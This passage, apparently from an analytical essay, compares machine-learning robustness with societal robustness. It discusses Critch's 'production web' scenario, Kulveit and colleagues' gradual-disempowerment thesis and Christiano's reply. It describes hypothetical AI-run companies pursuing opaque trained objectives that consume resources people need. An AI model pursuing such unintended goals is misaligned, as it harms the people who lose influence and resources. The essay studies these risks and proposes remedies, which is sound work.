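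Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, while people enjoy cheap goods. The companies eventually use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and oxygen. He retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and with banks that keep up instead of being bypassed, and it ends the same way. Competitive pressure acts as a control loop that removes slower ways of producing things, including those that rely on people.

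Making individual companies more responsible may not stop such a process. If 100 companies compete, and any one that automates fully would force the rest to follow, all 100 have to hold back. If each does so with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. This is the million-operations calculation on a smaller scale. A rule that binds every company avoids the problem. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure and finding ways for companies to cooperate more. He says researchers still have to work out how much pressure is tolerable.

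A fully automated company could compete as well as its rivals and still spend its profits as its human owners wish, so automation alone doesn't explain why the story ends badly. The catastrophe also requires that the companies' systems pursue something their owners didn't intend, or that the damage falls on people who have no say. Critch's story includes the first condition, since the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training. Goal robustness could therefore prevent part of the harm, but it would not stop well-controlled companies from polluting the air if their owners accept that.

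In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to detect attacks and respond with all-out retaliation, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. More robust AI would make the malfunction less likely. But Critch points out that the countries' policy of deterring threats with threats is also a cause, and under that policy a single error would be fatal even if errors became very rare.

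### Institutions that needed people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a cascade or an AI takeover. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but these institutions have also served people because they couldn't function without human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labor for more than a century. States needed taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Police and soldiers could also refuse orders.

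If AI does most of this work, a government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies and rely on automated security forces. It then loses much less by neglecting its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on human work may matter even more than elections, but that its importance is hard to recognize because nobody has experienced its absence.

This argument has the same structure as the CoinRun experiment, where good results in training didn't show whether the agents had learned to pursue the coin or the wall. For most of history, a state that wanted people's work had to serve them to some extent. Its good behavior therefore doesn't show what it would do if it no longer needed them.

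A few states have already experienced part of this shift. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. Citizens in turn take less part in politics. Norway remained a democracy after it became a major oil exporter, so strong institutions can apparently survive the change. But Norway still needs its people as workers and taxpayers, and even a dictatorship that lives on oil needs human soldiers, so there is no example yet of a state that needs almost none of its people.

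Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on a government to correct the economy, or on voters to correct the government, can move the problem from one institution to another. If people lose their wages and the state supports them instead, they keep an income, but the state gains leverage over them. If the state also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read.

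In this account, every AI system may do exactly what its user asks. Making each system more reliable would not prevent the loss of influence, and could speed it up by making AI a better substitute for workers. Critch's low score for robustness research is most convincing here. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted during gradual disempowerment. If mass unemployment or political conflict slowed AI development, people would have more time to respond.

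Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support people's participation. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the greater the incentive to evade it. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

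### Where the comparison with machine learning fails

Researchers can't say whether a society is robust until they have decided what it is supposed to preserve. A classifier's developers agree that calling a sheep a goat is an error, but people don't agree on what counts as failure for a society. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder scenario in which people grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy produces. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life falls. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might call the same society a success.

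People can also foresee a change and prepare for it, which a fixed model can't do. For example, a legislature could guarantee citizens a share of AI profits before they lose their jobs. But foresight also helps people who want to exploit a new rule or block one.

Robustness is usually good in machine learning, but a robust institution can be impossible to reform. A constitution that is hard to amend protects voting rights from a temporary majority, but it protects outdated rules just as well. Critch similarly describes a stuck society as robust to attempts to get it unstuck. He considers some robust processes good, including the routines of high-reliability organizations.

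The comparison also works poorly for harm that individually safe systems cause together. Plaut leaves such harm out of his framework, even though adding more agents is a kind of distributional shift. In the hiring simulation, each employer's choice might be defensible, and an applicant could still be rejected by every employer.

Christiano doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions. In a reply to Critch, he called this work one of the most important ways to make the world better, but expected most of it not to look like AI research. He thought firms and governments could use well-aligned AI much as they use human staff, and that AI systems representing different people could take part in markets and democracies. He also thought that, apart from alignment, one of the most important kinds of research was making AI better at tasks that help society choose a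 good direction.

Critch answered that giving everyone more power doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He wants developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, for instance by making it easy for others to see that a system is fair and beneficial. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, thought it too early to decide whether AI needs special institutions, since experiments with learning agents might reveal a harmful way of coordinating that requires a new kind of rule.

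### Predictions beyond resilience

Resilience researchers study how systems absorb shocks and recover, and they already recommend diversity, spare capacity and loose connections between parts. These include most of the recommendations that follow from Christiano's cascade. Critch also proposed weaker competitive pressure, and Kulveit and colleagues proposed taxes on AI, without needing the theory of distributional shift.

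The comparison does add a prediction for societies that suffer no breakdown. The distinction between keeping abilities and keeping goals suggests that an economy could stay highly productive while serving people less. In gradual disempowerment, production may grow and services may work better than ever, so a measure of recovery from shocks would show no problem. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether governments become less responsive to citizens as a smaller share of revenue comes from human work, including in countries that suffer no crisis.

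In performative prediction, more frequent corrections can keep a system swinging between errors if people react strongly enough to each one, even though faster feedback usually seems safer. A regulator might do better to limit how much influence one model has, or how far it may change at once. To apply the theorem's exact condition, the regulator would have to measure people's reactions, which may change as soon as they learn about the rule.

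In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few of the training levels helped a great deal. A government could similarly try new institutions in a few places where residents live on a share of AI profits instead of wages, before most of the country lives that way. But those places would still belong to a country that needs workers, so the trial could miss the change that matters, which is the country no longer needing them.
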